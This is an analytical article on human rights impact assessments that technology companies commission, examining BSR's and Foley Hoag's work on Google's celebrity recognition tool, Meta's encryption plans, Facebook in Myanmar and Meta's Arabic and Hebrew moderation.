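# Human Rights Impact Assessments That Technology Companies Commission of Their Own AI and Platform Products

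## How a commissioned human rights assessment works

A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) is a study of how a company's product, operation or presence in a country affects people's internationally recognised rights, with recommendations to the company. The classic subject is a mine or a large infrastructure project. Since 2018, Meta, Google and Microsoft have paid outside consultancies and law firms, known as assessors, to apply the method to social networks, messaging services, face recognition and cloud computing. The companies have published some of the results. Google and Meta have used BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a non-profit business network and consultancy, and Microsoft has used the law firm Foley Hoag.

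Assessors use the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (UNGPs) as their standard. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed these 31 principles in June 2011. They create no new obligations under international law, but under them every business is expected to respect human rights wherever it operates, in addition to obeying national law. Their central process is human rights due diligence, in which a company continually identifies, prevents, mitigates and accounts for the harm it does. The legal scholar Harrison (2023) notes in *Human Rights Due Diligence* that the phrase "human rights impact assessment" (HRIA) does not appear in the principles. An HRIA is one way to carry out the first part of due diligence, identifying harm.

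### Why companies commission them

The UNGPs don't require a company to hire an outsider, since Principle 18 also allows for in-house expertise. Companies do so for various reasons, including prior commitments. Meta's human rights policy commits it to due diligence under the UNGPs, and all three companies belong to the Global Network Initiative (GNI), an alliance of technology firms, civil society groups, investors and academics whose members pledge to protect free expression and privacy. When Facebook published its Myanmar assessment, after public outrage over the platform's part in the violence there, its product policy manager cited both the UNGPs and the GNI pledge (Warofka (2018), in *Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*). Microsoft acted under pressure from investors, who filed a resolution in 2021 and withdrew it once the company agreed to an assessment.

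Companies also have a legal motive for commissioning an assessment. According to the United Nations commentary on Principle 17, due diligence should help a company answer lawsuits by showing that it took every reasonable step to avoid involvement in an abuse, but companies should not expect due diligence to absolve them automatically.

### From contract to publication

The company begins by choosing the subject, signing the contract and agreeing what the study will exclude. *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies*, by Smith, Hart and colleagues at Foley Hoag (2023), left out Microsoft's specific contracts and its dealings with the military. The agreement may also specify what the company will publish, but the practitioners Harrison interviewed said it often does not.

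The assessor then reads documents and interviews people. For *Meta's Expansion of End-to-End Encryption* (2022), BSR reviewed public and non-public Meta material and interviewed the company's engineers and policy staff, then outside specialists in fields such as privacy, child protection and counterterrorism. Principle 18 also calls for "meaningful consultation" with rightsholders, the people whose rights the product may affect. Where that is not possible, it allows the assessor to consult others instead, such as independent experts and human rights defenders.

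Consulting affected people about a mine can mean hundreds of interviews. For a messaging service, BSR judged it impossible to reach a representative cross-section of more than 2.8 billion users, and consulted academics and civil society organisations instead. A practitioner with long experience of technology assessments gave Harrison the same reason and added that companies want to keep a product confidential before launch. Consulting such groups instead of affected people has become something like the normal method in this industry. Other practitioners in the same study held that work done without hearing from affected people falls short of full due diligence.

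BSR itself wrote that future assessments of encrypted messaging might benefit from talking to rightsholders directly.

Next the assessor lists the rights at stake. BSR worked through the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the main UN treaties and the core labour conventions, because a product that seems to concern only privacy may also affect freedom of movement or the right to take part in government. The assessor also lists benefits, but under Principle 11 a company cannot use them to offset the harms.

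The assessor then ranks the harms by severity, which combines scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and remediability (how far the victim can be restored to their earlier position). BSR usually also considers how likely each harm is over the next five years. Under Principle 24 a company should address all its harms, but if it cannot do so at once, it should start with the most severe and those that delay would make irreversible. The assessor judges severity relative to the company's other harms, so a harm does not have to pass a fixed threshold. Severity is somewhat less useful for ranking harms on a platform with billions of users. BSR conceded that scope there is almost always very large and that scale and remediability vary with context, so the ranking depends a good deal on the assessor's judgement.

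After working out how the company is involved in each harm, the assessor drafts recommendations. Meta and outside experts, for example, commented on BSR's draft of the encryption report before BSR revised it. The company then decides which recommendations to accept and whether to publish the report in full, in summary or not at all. Under Principle 21, companies should publish enough information for others to judge their response to a harm, and should report formally where the risks are severe. The principle does not call for them to publish the assessment itself.

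Even the assessor often can't see what happens after the assessment. Most of Harrison's interviewees had no part in following up their work. One who did described companies that closed an issue without keeping any record of what they had done or asking the affected people whether they were satisfied.

### Cause, contribute, directly linked

A company's duties depend on whether it causes a harm, contributes to it, or is linked to it without contributing. John Ruggie, who drafted the UNGPs, drew this distinction in a May 2016 letter and attached a different responsibility to each kind of involvement (Ruggie 2016).

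A company *causes* a harm when its own actions or omissions bring it about. It should stop or prevent the harm, and provide or cooperate in remedy for harm already done, such as compensation or an apology.

A company *contributes* to a harm when its actions or omissions play a part in a harm that another party causes. It should stop or prevent its contribution, use its leverage (its ability to change the other party's wrongful conduct) to reduce any remaining harm, and provide or cooperate in remedy.

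A harm is *directly linked* to a company when a business relationship connects it to the company's operations, products or services, but the company has neither caused nor contributed to it. The company should try to prevent or mitigate the harm. It should use any leverage it has or, if it has none, try to gain some, perhaps by offering a customer incentives or working with other companies. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing whether doing so would itself hurt people. It is not required to provide a remedy, though it may choose to help provide one.

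A hypothetical company makes software for ranking job applicants. If it uses the software on its own applicants and the software marks down disabled people, the company causes discrimination. If it sells the software to a supermarket chain without disclosing that its own tests showed the default settings mark down disabled people, it contributes to discrimination when the chain rejects disabled applicants. If the software is sound and the contract forbids discriminatory use, but the chain feeds in its own data to weed out trade unionists, the harm is directly linked to the software company. The company could threaten to suspend the licence, but the rejected trade unionists would have to seek compensation from the chain.

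BSR observed in *Human Rights Assessments in the Decisive Decade*, an undated article on its technology work, that technology companies do not typically cause harm themselves, but more often contribute to it or are directly linked to it through other people's use of their products. Most of the industry's cases therefore fall on the boundary where the duty of remedy begins. The UNGPs offer little help in drawing that boundary. Smith and colleagues found it unclear exactly how much responsibility Microsoft bears when it merely supplies a platform. An assessor's choice between "contributed" and "directly linked" can therefore decide whether the client, which is paying for the assessment, owes anything to the people harmed.

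### Audits, internal reviews and legal duties

An HRIA is easily confused with other kinds of review. It is an expert judgement, often about harms that have not happened yet, whereas an audit checks evidence against fixed criteria and ends in a formal opinion. A company's own staff carry out internal responsible-AI reviews, using the company's own rules. GNI's periodic assessments examine how a member applies the GNI principles across the company. Google completed its fifth GNI assessment and Meta its fourth in 2025, according to Anjum's *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (2026).

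European law makes some assessments compulsory. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms and search engines must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including risks to fundamental rights, and must pay for an independent audit of their compliance. Anjum reports that the Wikimedia Foundation based its first risk assessment under the Act partly on a voluntary HRIA from 2020. The EU's AI Act requires certain users of high-risk AI systems, mainly public bodies and providers of public services, to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights. It does not place this duty on the systems' makers as such. The duty was originally due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules by up to sixteen months.

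### Who pays, who chooses, who sees the data

The usual objection to commissioned HRIAs is that the company being assessed pays for the work. TeachBHR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment*, a teaching resource, describes this as a problem of bias that is common to all impact assessments and worst when consultants depend on companies for their income.

Assessors usually include a statement of independence. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) of Facebook in Myanmar states that Facebook funded the work and that BSR kept editorial control. Foley Hoag made a similar statement about its research, consultations and content. These statements deserve to be taken seriously, but editorial control covers only the text. The company still chooses the question and holds most of the evidence.

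In the disclaimer to its encryption report, BSR said that it relied on public information and on what Meta and third parties provided. It warned that its conclusions might suffer because of "facts, data, and context to which BSR was not privy", and told readers not to treat the document as an audit or certification. Readers therefore cannot tell from the report whether something important was missing, and perhaps BSR could not tell either, though the disclaimer is not an accusation that Meta withheld anything.

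Harrison's interviews with 22 practitioners provide the best evidence on how much the commercial relationship matters. The practitioners had experience of paid due diligence work across many industries, including technology. Most described cases in which relations with or within the client hindered their work. One client agreed to an assessment of workers' rights but excluded land issues, and another excluded union organising. Some practitioners found that clients who had promised to publish changed their minds after seeing the results. Others had lost contracts to cheaper rivals who spent little or no time in the field. One assessor found that a company's suppliers were implicated in the sexual exploitation of children. A second company with the same suppliers denied the problem because its consultant had never spoken to the local communities.

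Harrison sought out leading practitioners, partly through published reports, so those in the sample are probably better than average. But practitioners who compete for contracts have some reason to criticise their competitors, and few of the examples come from technology. The study is good evidence that these pressures exist, but a poor basis for estimating how often they spoil assessments of technology products.

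Defenders of commissioned assessments can reasonably point to the access a paid assessor gets. BSR read non-public documents and questioned Meta's engineers, which few outside critics get to do. An assessor who starts early can also influence a design before it is settled, and BSR worked alongside Meta's decision-making for almost two years. But Mark Zuckerberg had publicly set out the move towards encrypted messaging seven months before Meta commissioned the study, so BSR probably had more room to influence how Meta made the move than whether it did. Working early also meant that BSR never reviewed the finished product.

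Outside experts may soften their findings to keep their influence over a company. Harrison cites two interviewees who persuaded companies to act on serious issues. One of them also described rewording a finding that bullying was "pervasive" among a client's leaders, for fear that the client would otherwise ignore the rest of the report. That may well have been the right decision for the workers concerned, but anyone reading the final version would have learned less than the assessor knew. McVey (2022) studied external experts involved in two multinationals' implementation of the UNGPs and found them acting as diplomats and legitimizers as well as critics and sources of knowledge. An expert who fills all these roles will probably soften some findings.

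The remaining safeguard is the assessor's reputation. Techdirt, a technology news site, wrote in *Social Responsibility Organization Says Meta's Embrace Of Encryption Is Important* that Meta paid for the encryption report, but that BSR is not the kind of organisation to sacrifice its reputation for a client. Techdirt already agreed with the report's conclusions, so its trust in BSR is slightly weaker evidence. The larger problem is that concern for reputation restrains an assessor only when outsiders can inspect the work, and BSR says that most of its technology assessments have not been published, which leaves the client as the main judge of their quality.

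Outsiders also have no agreed standard for judging the reports they do see. Oxfam has developed criteria for the process and content of company-commissioned HRIAs, but practitioners told Harrison that their field had no consensus even on minimum standards. *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI* (Latonero and Agarwal, 2021) suggests that effective and transparent assessments may require a mix of voluntary and mandatory measures. Harrison goes further and argues for complete disclosure to regulators and campaigners, because companies that write their own summaries tend to leave out key details. Companies commonly object that full reports would expose commercial secrets, but Harrison replies that mining and oil companies, whose business is similarly sensitive, have published comprehensive reports.

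## Assessments before release: Google's celebrity recognition and Meta's encryption

In 2019, BSR assessed a Google tool that recognises famous faces in video. From 2019 to 2021, it assessed Meta's expansion of encrypted messaging. Both companies were still designing their products at the time. Google's tool had a narrow use and few customers, while Meta's plan affected billions of people and required BSR to weigh rights that no available design could fully protect at once.

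### Google's celebrity recognition tool

On 30 October 2019, Google added Celebrity Recognition to two of its cloud services for analysing images and video. Studios and broadcasters could use the tool to identify the famous people in each scene or frame of their footage. The software matched faces against a database of several thousand people, which Google had built from licensed photographs. Barnes and Schwartz (2019), in *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers*, presented the tool as a way to avoid the cost of tagging video by hand. Google offered it only to approved media and entertainment companies and partners.

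BSR's findings are public only in a four-page executive summary, *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019). (An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software use Google's.) One risk was that a database might take in people who never sought fame, including children, because there is no agreed definition of a celebrity. Consent was also hard to establish, because several companies may hold records of what a performer agreed to.

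BSR also argued that famous people can be vulnerable. They face much more harassment than most private individuals, especially if their race, religion or sexuality attracts hostility. Labelled images could also help someone make fake or hateful material about them. The danger was lower with mainstream film than with news, users' own videos or closed-circuit television.

BSR also expected governments to make more demands once officials knew that broadcasters could find a particular person in their archives. Governments might order a company to blur or remove footage of a politically active actor, or to hand over data on where the actor had been.

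Google answered most of the recommendations with a stated intention, and at launch it announced matching safeguards.

| Recommendation | Google's stated intention | Google's announcement at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service that limit the footage customers may use and address hate speech, child rights, surveillance and censorship | Limit use to professionally filmed media that the customer owns or has adequate consent to use; apply existing acceptable-use policies | Expanded terms of service |
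| A narrow definition of celebrity, covering only people who deliberately sought a public role | Include only people whose main profession involves voluntarily being the subject of media attention | A fixed list of actors and athletes, to which customers cannot add anyone |
| An opt-out for celebrities | Let celebrities ask for removal from the database | A request form in the product's documentation |
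| Vetting of customers | Require a customer to be in entertainment, media or sport, declare a permitted use and use only professional footage | Manual review of every applicant |
| Regular discussions with customers to find misuse, plus guidance and training | None given | None given |

The fixed list was probably the strongest safeguard, because customers who couldn't add faces had no easy way to use the tool to identify employees or protesters. Terms of service work only if customers obey them. The definition of "celebrity" at launch was also narrower than the one in the summary, which might have covered politicians or television presenters.

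Google did less about consent. BSR reasoned that a narrow definition of celebrity would respect informed consent because people in the database would have chosen public life. But actors do not agree to face recognition by choosing to appear in films, and an actor who had never heard of the tool stayed in the database by default. Neither the summary nor the launch announcement gives a minimum age, so child actors may have been eligible.

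Some evidence suggests that Google put the vetting into practice. Google Cloud published an application form that asked for the applicant's company, work email address and cloud project number, and restricted the tool to professionally produced media. The form does not show how strictly Google judged applications.

BSR warned that celebrity recognition products might identify people of some races more accurately than others, but it did not review performance data for Google's tool, which Google handled in a separate process. Readers of the summary therefore cannot tell whether the tool had this fault. Google also had little insight into what customers did with the tool after approval. BSR recommended regular discussions with customers to address this problem, but this is the only recommendation for which the summary records no commitment from Google.

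The Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Report on Human Rights Impact of AI-Driven Advertising Practices* (2024) argued that Google's targeted advertising, which affects billions of people and brings in most of the company's revenue, deserved the same scrutiny as the celebrity tool. This is a fair criticism of Google's priorities, though not of the assessment itself. Google's *Respecting rights* credited the assessment with building human rights expertise across several teams and encouraging product managers to think differently, but outsiders have little means of checking this.

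Google no longer sells the tool. Google Cloud deprecated the image version on 16 September 2024 and set its shutdown for 16 September 2025, without giving a reason or mentioning the safeguards. Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API Deprecations* lists the same dates for the video version. The opt-out and customer vetting lost their purpose when the product closed. The rest of the video service is due to close in September 2027, and Google recommends that users move to Gemini, its family of general-purpose AI models.

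The company has also rewritten the AI Principles that Barnes and Schwartz cited when they launched the tool. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* calls the new reference to human rights almost meaningless compared with the old one. If Google built a similar tool today, its staff would have a weaker written commitment to apply.

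### What Meta had decided before the assessment

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company that carries the message cannot read it, so it cannot give the contents to the police.

In 2019, WhatsApp already used end-to-end encryption by default. Messenger users could turn it on for individual conversations, and Instagram did not offer it. Meta's formal response to the assessment (Meta, 2022) describes Mark Zuckerberg's March 2019 announcement as a plan to encrypt Messenger and Instagram messages by default. Meta had therefore decided in principle to do this before it commissioned BSR that October.

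Meta had not yet decided how users would report abuse, which behaviour it would monitor or how it would protect children, and Zuckerberg had promised to consult experts before full implementation. BSR also examined the option of not expanding encryption, although the plan was already public.

Meta published the whole assessment in April 2022, along with a response to every recommendation, so outsiders can examine BSR's reasoning far more closely than in the Google case. Meta typically shares only "insights and actions" from such work in its annual human rights reports.

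### Privacy against the protection of children

BSR argued for encryption because other rights depend on privacy. People who fear that someone is reading their messages may stop discussing politics, practising their religion or organising protests. Activists and journalists under repressive governments can be detained, tortured or killed if their messages are exposed. Encryption also protects users from Meta's staff, some of whom could read unencrypted messages. BSR pointed to Twitter, where the Saudi government had used employees to spy on users.

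But encryption would make it harder to detect six kinds of abuse that already occurred on unencrypted messaging services: child sexual exploitation, viral hate speech and disinformation, covert influence campaigns, illegal sales, human trafficking and terrorism.

The sexual exploitation of children was the hardest case. In 2018 the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of such abuse, received more than 18.4 million reports, 12 million of them from Messenger. NCMEC estimated that encryption would make over half of such reports impossible. The month BSR began work, senior law enforcement officials from the United States, Britain and Australia asked Zuckerberg to halt the plan. BSR noted that more than 90% of the material Meta reported duplicated earlier reports, so there were far fewer victims than reports, but it accepted that victims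 suffer again each time someone shares the images.

The UNGPs do not explain what a company should do when two rights conflict, so BSR borrowed a test from human rights courts. A restriction on a right must serve a legitimate aim, be proportionate, not discriminate, and be necessary, meaning that nothing less intrusive would achieve the same aim. The company should also preserve as much of the principle behind the restricted right as it can.

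BSR applied the test in both directions. It first considered whether Meta could justify restricting everyone's privacy to protect children, by leaving messages unencrypted or weakening the encryption. The aim was legitimate, but BSR found the restriction neither necessary nor proportionate, because Meta had other ways to protect them. It could scan unencrypted profile photos, make it easier for children to report adults, and look for suspicious behaviour, such as an account that rapidly joins and leaves hundreds of groups.

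BSR then considered encrypting messages without any scanning, which restricts children's right to protection. It concluded that this would be unjustified if Meta had a workable way to detect abuse images without breaking the encryption. No such method existed, so BSR advised Meta to proceed with encryption and invest heavily in prevention.

The argument from necessity is more convincing for grooming than for the circulation of images. Meta can use behavioural signals and user reports to interrupt an adult who is approaching a child. But people who willingly trade abuse images do not report one another, and BSR conceded that only detection and blocking can fully stop the sharing. BSR therefore had not shown, by its own definition of necessity, that Meta could reach this goal by other means. Its conclusion has to rest on proportionality, the claim that stopping the sharing would not justify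 the loss of privacy for billions of people. Many people would agree, but this is a value judgement that the test alone cannot settle.

BSR's treatment of discrimination is also thin. When it considered the harm to children, it set discrimination aside because it judged that the harm would not fall disproportionately on certain groups. But elsewhere in the report, BSR described children as especially vulnerable and said that vulnerable groups bear more of the harm from encryption.

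Some child-protection organisations had proposed compromises, such as limiting encryption to adults or delaying it until safe scanning was possible. BSR objected that an adults-only rule would leave out teenagers whose physical safety might depend on private messages, and would do little about adults who share images with each other. A delay would leave everyone's messages exposed in the meantime.

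### Scanning on the user's device

Client-side scanning is meant to detect abuse images while keeping messages encrypted. In the usual design, software on the phone computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each image before encrypting it. The software then compares the hash with a database of known abuse images and can block or report a match. The message still travels encrypted, but the software has already inspected it.

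BSR concluded that nearly all such methods would undermine the encryption and that Meta should not pursue them. The possible exception was homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to process data without decrypting it. Meta researched one version and found that checking a single message would take about 20 million seconds, or more than seven months. Even a fast version would find only images already in the database, and would miss new material and live abuse over video.

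BSR's deeper concern was that if Meta showed it could check encrypted messages against a database, a government could order the company to add images that criticised the government. Apple had met the same objection in August 2021, when it announced a plan to check photos on users' devices before they reached its cloud storage, and it paused the plan. Sceptics had raised similar fears in 2009 about PhotoDNA, which many companies use to detect abuse images on unencrypted services. BSR acknowledged that those fears had not come true, but argued that governments now regulate online content much more aggressively.

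The assessment advised Meta to keep researching methods that leave the encryption intact, and to deploy one only after a separate human rights review. It recommended against scanning for child abuse images if doing so would probably lead to significant restrictions on free expression, even if the technology worked.

### Meta's answers to the 45 recommendations

Meta committed to implement 34 of BSR's 45 recommendations and to implement four in part. It agreed to study the feasibility of six more and rejected one, which called for continued research into client-side scanning. Meta argued that users expect only the sender and recipient to know or infer what a message contains. In its view, any scanning that reveals something about the content without users' consent violates that expectation, even if homomorphic encryption leaves the message's encryption mathematically intact.

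This position is coherent, and many privacy advocates share it, but it is hard to square with BSR's finding on responsibility. BSR judged that Meta would be directly linked to abuse on its encrypted services if it took reasonable precautions, but that without them it would contribute to the abuse and so owe the victims remedy. These precautions included scanning by a method such as homomorphic encryption, if that ever became feasible and safe. Meta declined to look for such a method. Its refusal made little practical difference in 2022, when no such method worked, but it could matter more as computing improves.

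The total of 34 overstates Meta's commitments. Meta used the label "implementing" for steps it had already taken as well as for new ones. For instance, it applied the label to a recommendation to verify users' reports, citing a technique that Messenger had used since 2016. BSR also asked Meta to measure how well user reporting keeps people safe and to publish the results. Meta marked this as "implementing" but promised only to keep assessing the matter for its own purposes.

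Meta partially accepted BSR's recommendation that reliable outside organisations, as well as Meta's own staff, audit the machine-learning systems used to detect abuse. Its response was closer to a refusal, because it said that third-party audits were neither appropriate nor effective and that it would rely on internal assessments.

Meta reported that it had shortened the process for reporting abuse, let users mark a report as involving a child and shown children warnings about suspicious contacts. It also said that reporting had grown by close to 50% in a year, which suggests the tools became easier to use but does not show that abuse fell. Meta had announced its general approach to safety in December 2021, after BSR finished its main work but before the results were public. It is hard to know how many of the changes Meta would have made without BSR.

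BSR also recommended that Meta campaign for encryption and resist governments that tried to weaken it, and Meta readily accepted this recommendation. GigaLaw's *Nonprofit Organization Endorses Meta's Plan to Expand Encryption* said the report gave the company "more ammunition" in its dispute with Britain and other countries. An assessment that a company can use in its lobbying deserves a sceptical reading. Still, the recommendation follows from BSR's analysis, and independent privacy groups had long argued for the same thing.

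Meta promised to report its progress on the recommendations in its annual human rights reports. Its web page *End-to-End Encryption* repeats the figures from April 2022, which cover what Meta agreed to do and don't show how much of it the company has done.

### Messenger goes ahead, Instagram turns back

Meta had expected to finish encrypting both services in 2023. By December of that year it was rolling out encryption for all personal chats and calls on Messenger. WeProtect Global Alliance, which works against online child sexual abuse, urged the company in its *Statement on Meta's roll out of end-to-end encryption* (2023) to reconsider until experts better understood the effects on children. The alliance accepted that privacy matters but feared that the move would seriously hinder the detection of abuse.

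Meta never made encryption the default on Instagram. It introduced encryption as an option in 2023, announced in March 2026 that it would withdraw the option, and removed it on 8 May, according to Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back*. Meta can now read the contents of Instagram direct messages, including photos and voice notes.

A Meta spokesperson said that very few people had turned the option on and that anyone who wanted encryption could use WhatsApp. Sifaoui (2026) replied in *Built to fail* that low uptake was predictable because Meta had left the feature off by default and offered it only in some regions. BSR's assessment supports this objection. BSR argued in 2022 that privacy should not be reserved for technically skilled people who know how to opt in, and Meta planned at the time to encrypt Instagram for everyone.

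Child-protection groups had reason to welcome Instagram's removal of end-to-end encryption, because it lets Meta check for known abuse images in conversations it could not read before. Information Age's *Instagram ditches end-to-end encryption* reports that these groups and law enforcement agencies had put sustained pressure on Meta, though the company gave only low usage as its reason. If usage was as low as Meta says, the gain for children is probably small. The harm may fall mostly on people who particularly need privacy. NNEDV's *The Rollback of Instagram Encryption, and What It Means for Survivor Safety* argues that the removal significantly changes the safety of domestic violence survivors and the advocates who help them.

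BSR had warned that if Meta chose not to encrypt its messaging services, it could contribute to the harm caused when outsiders access private messages. Withdrawing Instagram's little-used encryption option while keeping WhatsApp encrypted is a much milder step than that, but the same reasoning applies to anyone harmed through an Instagram message that encryption would have protected. Under Principle 18 of the UNGPs, a company should assess human rights effects before a major change to a product. In the statement Information Age quoted, Meta's spokesperson mentioned usage and WhatsApp but no new assessment.

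## Assessments after harm: Facebook in Myanmar, Israel and Palestine, and India

Meta also commissioned assessments of three places where people had already used its platforms to spread hatred. It published the full Myanmar report in 2018. In 2022 it released a ten-page report by BSR on Israel and Palestine, and about four pages on India that it wrote itself.

### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. A UN fact-finding mission concluded a year later that the security forces had committed serious crimes under international law. The mission also found that Facebook was an effective platform for spreading hate speech, according to *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris. Facebook had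 too few moderators, had trouble with local fonts, and was slow to act on threats against activists who seemed to be helping the UN.

BSR worked on its assessment from May to September 2018. Its staff visited Myanmar twice, once for meetings that Facebook ran and once independently, and consulted about 60 people, including activists, officials and technology start-ups. BSR also interviewed Facebook employees, and Facebook commented on a draft of the report. BSR did not set out to investigate crimes, and its brief excluded conclusions about how well Facebook carried out its policies.

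BSR found that a minority of users were spreading hate speech and inciting violence on Facebook, and that activists, women and minorities were censoring themselves as a result. It cautioned that nobody fully understood how posts were related to offline violence. Myanmar had about 20 million internet users and about as many Facebook users. Many people were new to both. Phone shops often set up accounts for their customers, and some shopkeepers later used the passwords for extortion. Most of the people BSR consulted worried more about violence than about Facebook deleting too much content. Civil society groups had been raising concerns with Facebook since 2012.

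BSR advised Facebook to adopt a human rights policy, build a team that knew Myanmar, and remove more of the misinformation that could lead to violence. It also recommended that Facebook publish enforcement figures for the country, look into preserving deleted posts as evidence, and plan for the 2020 elections.

Facebook announced its changes along with the report. Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, wrote that the company had hired 99 reviewers who spoke the country's languages. It was now removing misinformation that might contribute to imminent violence, and using AI to limit the spread of violent and dehumanising comments until moderators had checked them. Of the hate speech it acted on, Facebook found 63% before anyone reported it, up from 13% in late 2017. That is a real improvement in detection, but the figure leaves out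 hate speech that Facebook missed.

### How much the Myanmar report admitted

Some news outlets treated the report as an admission of fault, but the clearest admission came from Facebook. Warofka wrote that BSR had concluded that "we weren't doing enough" before 2018 to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence, and that Facebook agreed. BSR was more guarded, reporting that many of the people it consulted, and Facebook, thought past efforts had fallen short. It attributed local distrust of the company to an "actual or perceived lack of sufficient action". Warofka also said BSR had acknowledged that Facebook was now taking the right corrective actions, although BSR had not assessed how well they worked.

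Opinio Juris was therefore right that the report was milder than its reception suggested. The blog called it "anodyne" and complained that it dealt with the atrocities only in passing. BSR had openly chosen to concentrate on the future, and *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* explains that BSR did not want to repeat what was already known. But the report does not explain why Facebook responded so slowly to years of warnings, although BSR was unusually well placed to find out because it could question the company's employees.

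Some of the blog's other complaints are unfair. It said that BSR had not addressed the UN mission's criticisms, but BSR made recommendations on moderators, fonts and national data, all of which the mission had raised. The blog also said that BSR had ignored the possibility that Facebook was "directly linked" to harm, but BSR found such a link for security, privacy, discrimination and children's rights.

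The finding deserves more criticism than the blog gave it. BSR reasoned that users, not Facebook, posted the incitement. Yet it also judged that Facebook *contributed* to violations of free expression when it deleted posts by mistake. On this view, Facebook was more responsible for wrongly deleting a harmless post than for leaving up a call to violence. The UNGPs count omissions as well as actions, as BSR noted in its later review of Israel and Palestine, and a company that fails to act on repeated warnings has arguably contributed to the harm. BSR could reply that it was rating future risks after Facebook had started to act, but then the report contains no verdict on Facebook's responsibility for what happened in 2017.

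BSR also said very little about ranking algorithms. It noted that an algorithm ranked Facebook's News Feed but did not examine whether the ranking favoured inflammatory posts. Its closest recommendation was that Facebook study how hate speech spreads in Myanmar, for instance by mapping networks of users, and act on the findings. This was a serious gap. If Facebook's software showed hateful posts to more people because they attracted attention, the company did more than host them, and "directly linked" becomes hard to defend as a description of its role in the harm.

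That classification also meant that Facebook owed the victims no remedy, and BSR explicitly declined to recommend one. BSR suggested instead that the company cooperate with investigators and tell victims about any remedies that might become available elsewhere.

Facebook did cooperate, though slowly. In 2018 it said it was preserving data from accounts and pages it had removed. In August 2020 it added a note to Warofka's post saying it had begun giving data to the UN body collecting evidence of crimes in Myanmar. Neither the post nor the note offered the Rohingya compensation. Meta (2024) says the company has also developed a way for international courts to ask it to keep relevant data for longer. This may help prosecutors, but it does not remedy the harm to individual victims.

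### Arabic and Hebrew moderation in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas. Civil society groups wrote to Meta to complain about restrictions on Palestinian speech and a rise in antisemitic content. That September, the Oversight Board, an external body that Meta created to review its moderation decisions, recommended an independent examination of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. It also asked Meta to publish the report.

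BSR carried out the review between September 2021 and April 2022. Meta commissioned it as "rapid" due diligence, which is narrower than a full HRIA, so that work could start quickly. BSR examined internal enforcement data and individual cases, and interviewed affected people and Meta's staff.

BSR concluded that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' rights to free expression, assembly, political participation and non-discrimination. BSR had been much less direct about violence in Myanmar, where it attributed the harm to users.

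Relative to the number of users, Meta wrongly removed more content in Arabic than in Hebrew, and it more often left up Hebrew content that broke the rules. Its classifiers, the algorithms that flag posts likely to violate a policy, were part of the cause. Meta had one for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, which helps explain why it detected potential violations in Arabic at a much higher rate.

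The Arabic classifiers were also probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. Meta trained them on the decisions of human reviewers. BSR thought that reviewers might be receiving posts in dialects they did not understand, in which case the classifiers would tend to repeat the reviewers' mistakes.

Staffing made things worse, because Meta had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the preceding weeks and had up to ten times as many cases as usual on peak days. In one case, an outsourced Meta worker added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags after taking terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. Many people were using the hashtag to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had entered on 7 May. Users reported the block four days later.

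BSR found no intentional bias, but it found unintentional bias, where apparently neutral rules affected some groups more than others. For example, Meta punished praise for designated terrorist organisations especially harshly. Hamas was designated, but it also governed Gaza, and the policy made no exception for praising its work as a government. Palestinians were therefore more likely than Israelis to break the rules when discussing local politics.

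BSR considered the data behind its findings too unreliable for formal disclosure and did not publish it. It also had no figures on how often people broke the rules in each language, so it could not say what removal rates would have been fair. The missing classifier and the blocked hashtag are well-documented failures, but readers cannot tell how large the overall disparity was.

Reactions to the report varied. Meta's *Due Diligence on Israel and Palestine* highlighted the "good practice" BSR had identified. Access Now, a digital rights group, said of Meta's bias that "now we have the receipts to prove it". In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), human rights organisations accused Meta of deliberate censorship, which goes beyond BSR's findings. Those findings are public, so anyone can compare them with these accounts.

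### Three years of progress reports

Meta responded to all 21 of BSR's recommendations in September 2022. It committed to implementing ten and partly implementing four, said it would assess the feasibility of six, and rejected one, which asked it to fund public research on how counterterrorism law should apply to social media. It also stated that publishing its response did not mean it accepted any of BSR's findings. Facebook had been more willing to admit fault over Myanmar.

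By the time the report came out, Meta had made some of the changes, launching a Hebrew classifier and requiring its own experts to approve additions to the blocklists. Meta (2023) reported that it now restricted Facebook profiles from the seventh strike (a recorded violation) instead of the second. In 2024 it narrowed its ban on praising dangerous organisations and allowed more discussion of subjects such as elections and peace agreements. That November it launched a system to send Arabic posts to moderators likely to understand the dialect. These are specific responses to problems BSR found, although the evidence for them comes from Meta.

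In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 recommendations as fully implemented and one as in progress, and said it would take no further action on four. The total of 16 is generous, because a recommendation can be "complete" under Meta's definition when it is only partly implemented, and four of the 16 were already complete in September 2022. BSR had asked for more staff to handle urgent reports from governments and partner organisations. Meta clarified the scope of the system for civil society groups, improved its tools and declared the work complete "in line with the spirit of the recommendation".

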